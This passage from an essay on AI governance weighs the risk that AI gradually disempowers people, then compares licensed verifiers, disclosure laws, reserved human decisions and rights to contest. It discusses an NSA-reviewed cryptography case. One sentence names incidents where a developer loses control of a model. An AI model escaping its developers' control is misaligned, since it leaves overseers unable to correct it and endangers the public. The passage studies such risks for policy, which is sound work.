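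Critics reply that the argument underrates what well-behaved AI systems could do for ordinary people. If everyone had an AI adviser that served their interests, it could warn them when a new law would weaken their position and help them organize against it. People could also keep their votes and own shares in the companies, even if nobody needed their labour. Machines have already taken over most farm work without leaving the descendants of farm workers powerless.

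The farming example is weak, because those workers moved to factories and offices that needed them. The point about advisers is better, but a million people with good advisers may still fail to act together. Each company might prefer that all companies hire more people, yet replace its own staff because its competitors are replacing theirs. The argument is also hard to test, because the early stages of the change it describes would look much like ordinary automation. It is probably best to treat it as a warning about a plausible danger. People can watch for signs such as a falling share of income going to workers or fewer officials with the power to refuse an order.

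### Verifiers, disclosure and reserved decisions

Several proposals would give outsiders more control over AI companies, though each secures only some of the four parts of governing.

| Arrangement | Setting aims | Detecting errors | Stopping or correcting | Holding someone responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Government sets the required results | Strong where tests exist | Strong if release requires approval | A verifier can lose its licence |
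| Duties to disclose | No | Helps outsiders look | Not directly | Creates a record |
| Reserved human decisions | Yes, for those decisions | No | Yes, before the decision takes effect | Names a person |
| Rights to contest | No | Brings individual errors to light | Yes, if a court can suspend the system | Makes the owner answer in public |

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. This would bring in technical skill that governments often lack. But companies would choose which regulator to pay, so they may prefer a lenient one, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies. The government would have to test the regulators' work and revoke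 licences when it was poor. Some versions would also weaken developers' responsibility, such as SB 813, a 2025 California bill that proposed giving developers some protection from lawsuits if a licensed body had certified them.

Disclosure duties are easier to impose. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. These incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, but they don't seem to include the discovery of a weakness in encryption, because nothing has gone wrong with the model. A law about dangerous knowledge would have to cover findings as well as accidents, and let companies report them confidentially.

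Governments can also reserve certain decisions for people. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. These rules keep a person in charge of the aim and the final step, but they don't help that person detect errors. Detecting them takes evidence and time, which is why European rules on human oversight and proposals to examine companies' staff also address what supervisors understand.

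In the cryptography case, the US government had some of these powers informally. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government has handled the discoveries smartly. The NSA has the technical staff to detect errors and, in practice, some power to stop a release. But voters can't hold it responsible for decisions they never hear about, and because it breaks codes, it has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

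A licensed verifier with security clearance could give a second opinion and report to legislators in private. Governments could also set a date by which the companies must publish the details. Security researchers already set such deadlines for ordinary software flaws. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public. Replacing an encryption algorithm takes years, so the deadline would have to be much longer, with a way to extend it if hospitals or power stations were still exposed. When the details came out, cryptographers could judge whether the danger had justified the secrecy, and voters would know whom to ask about it.
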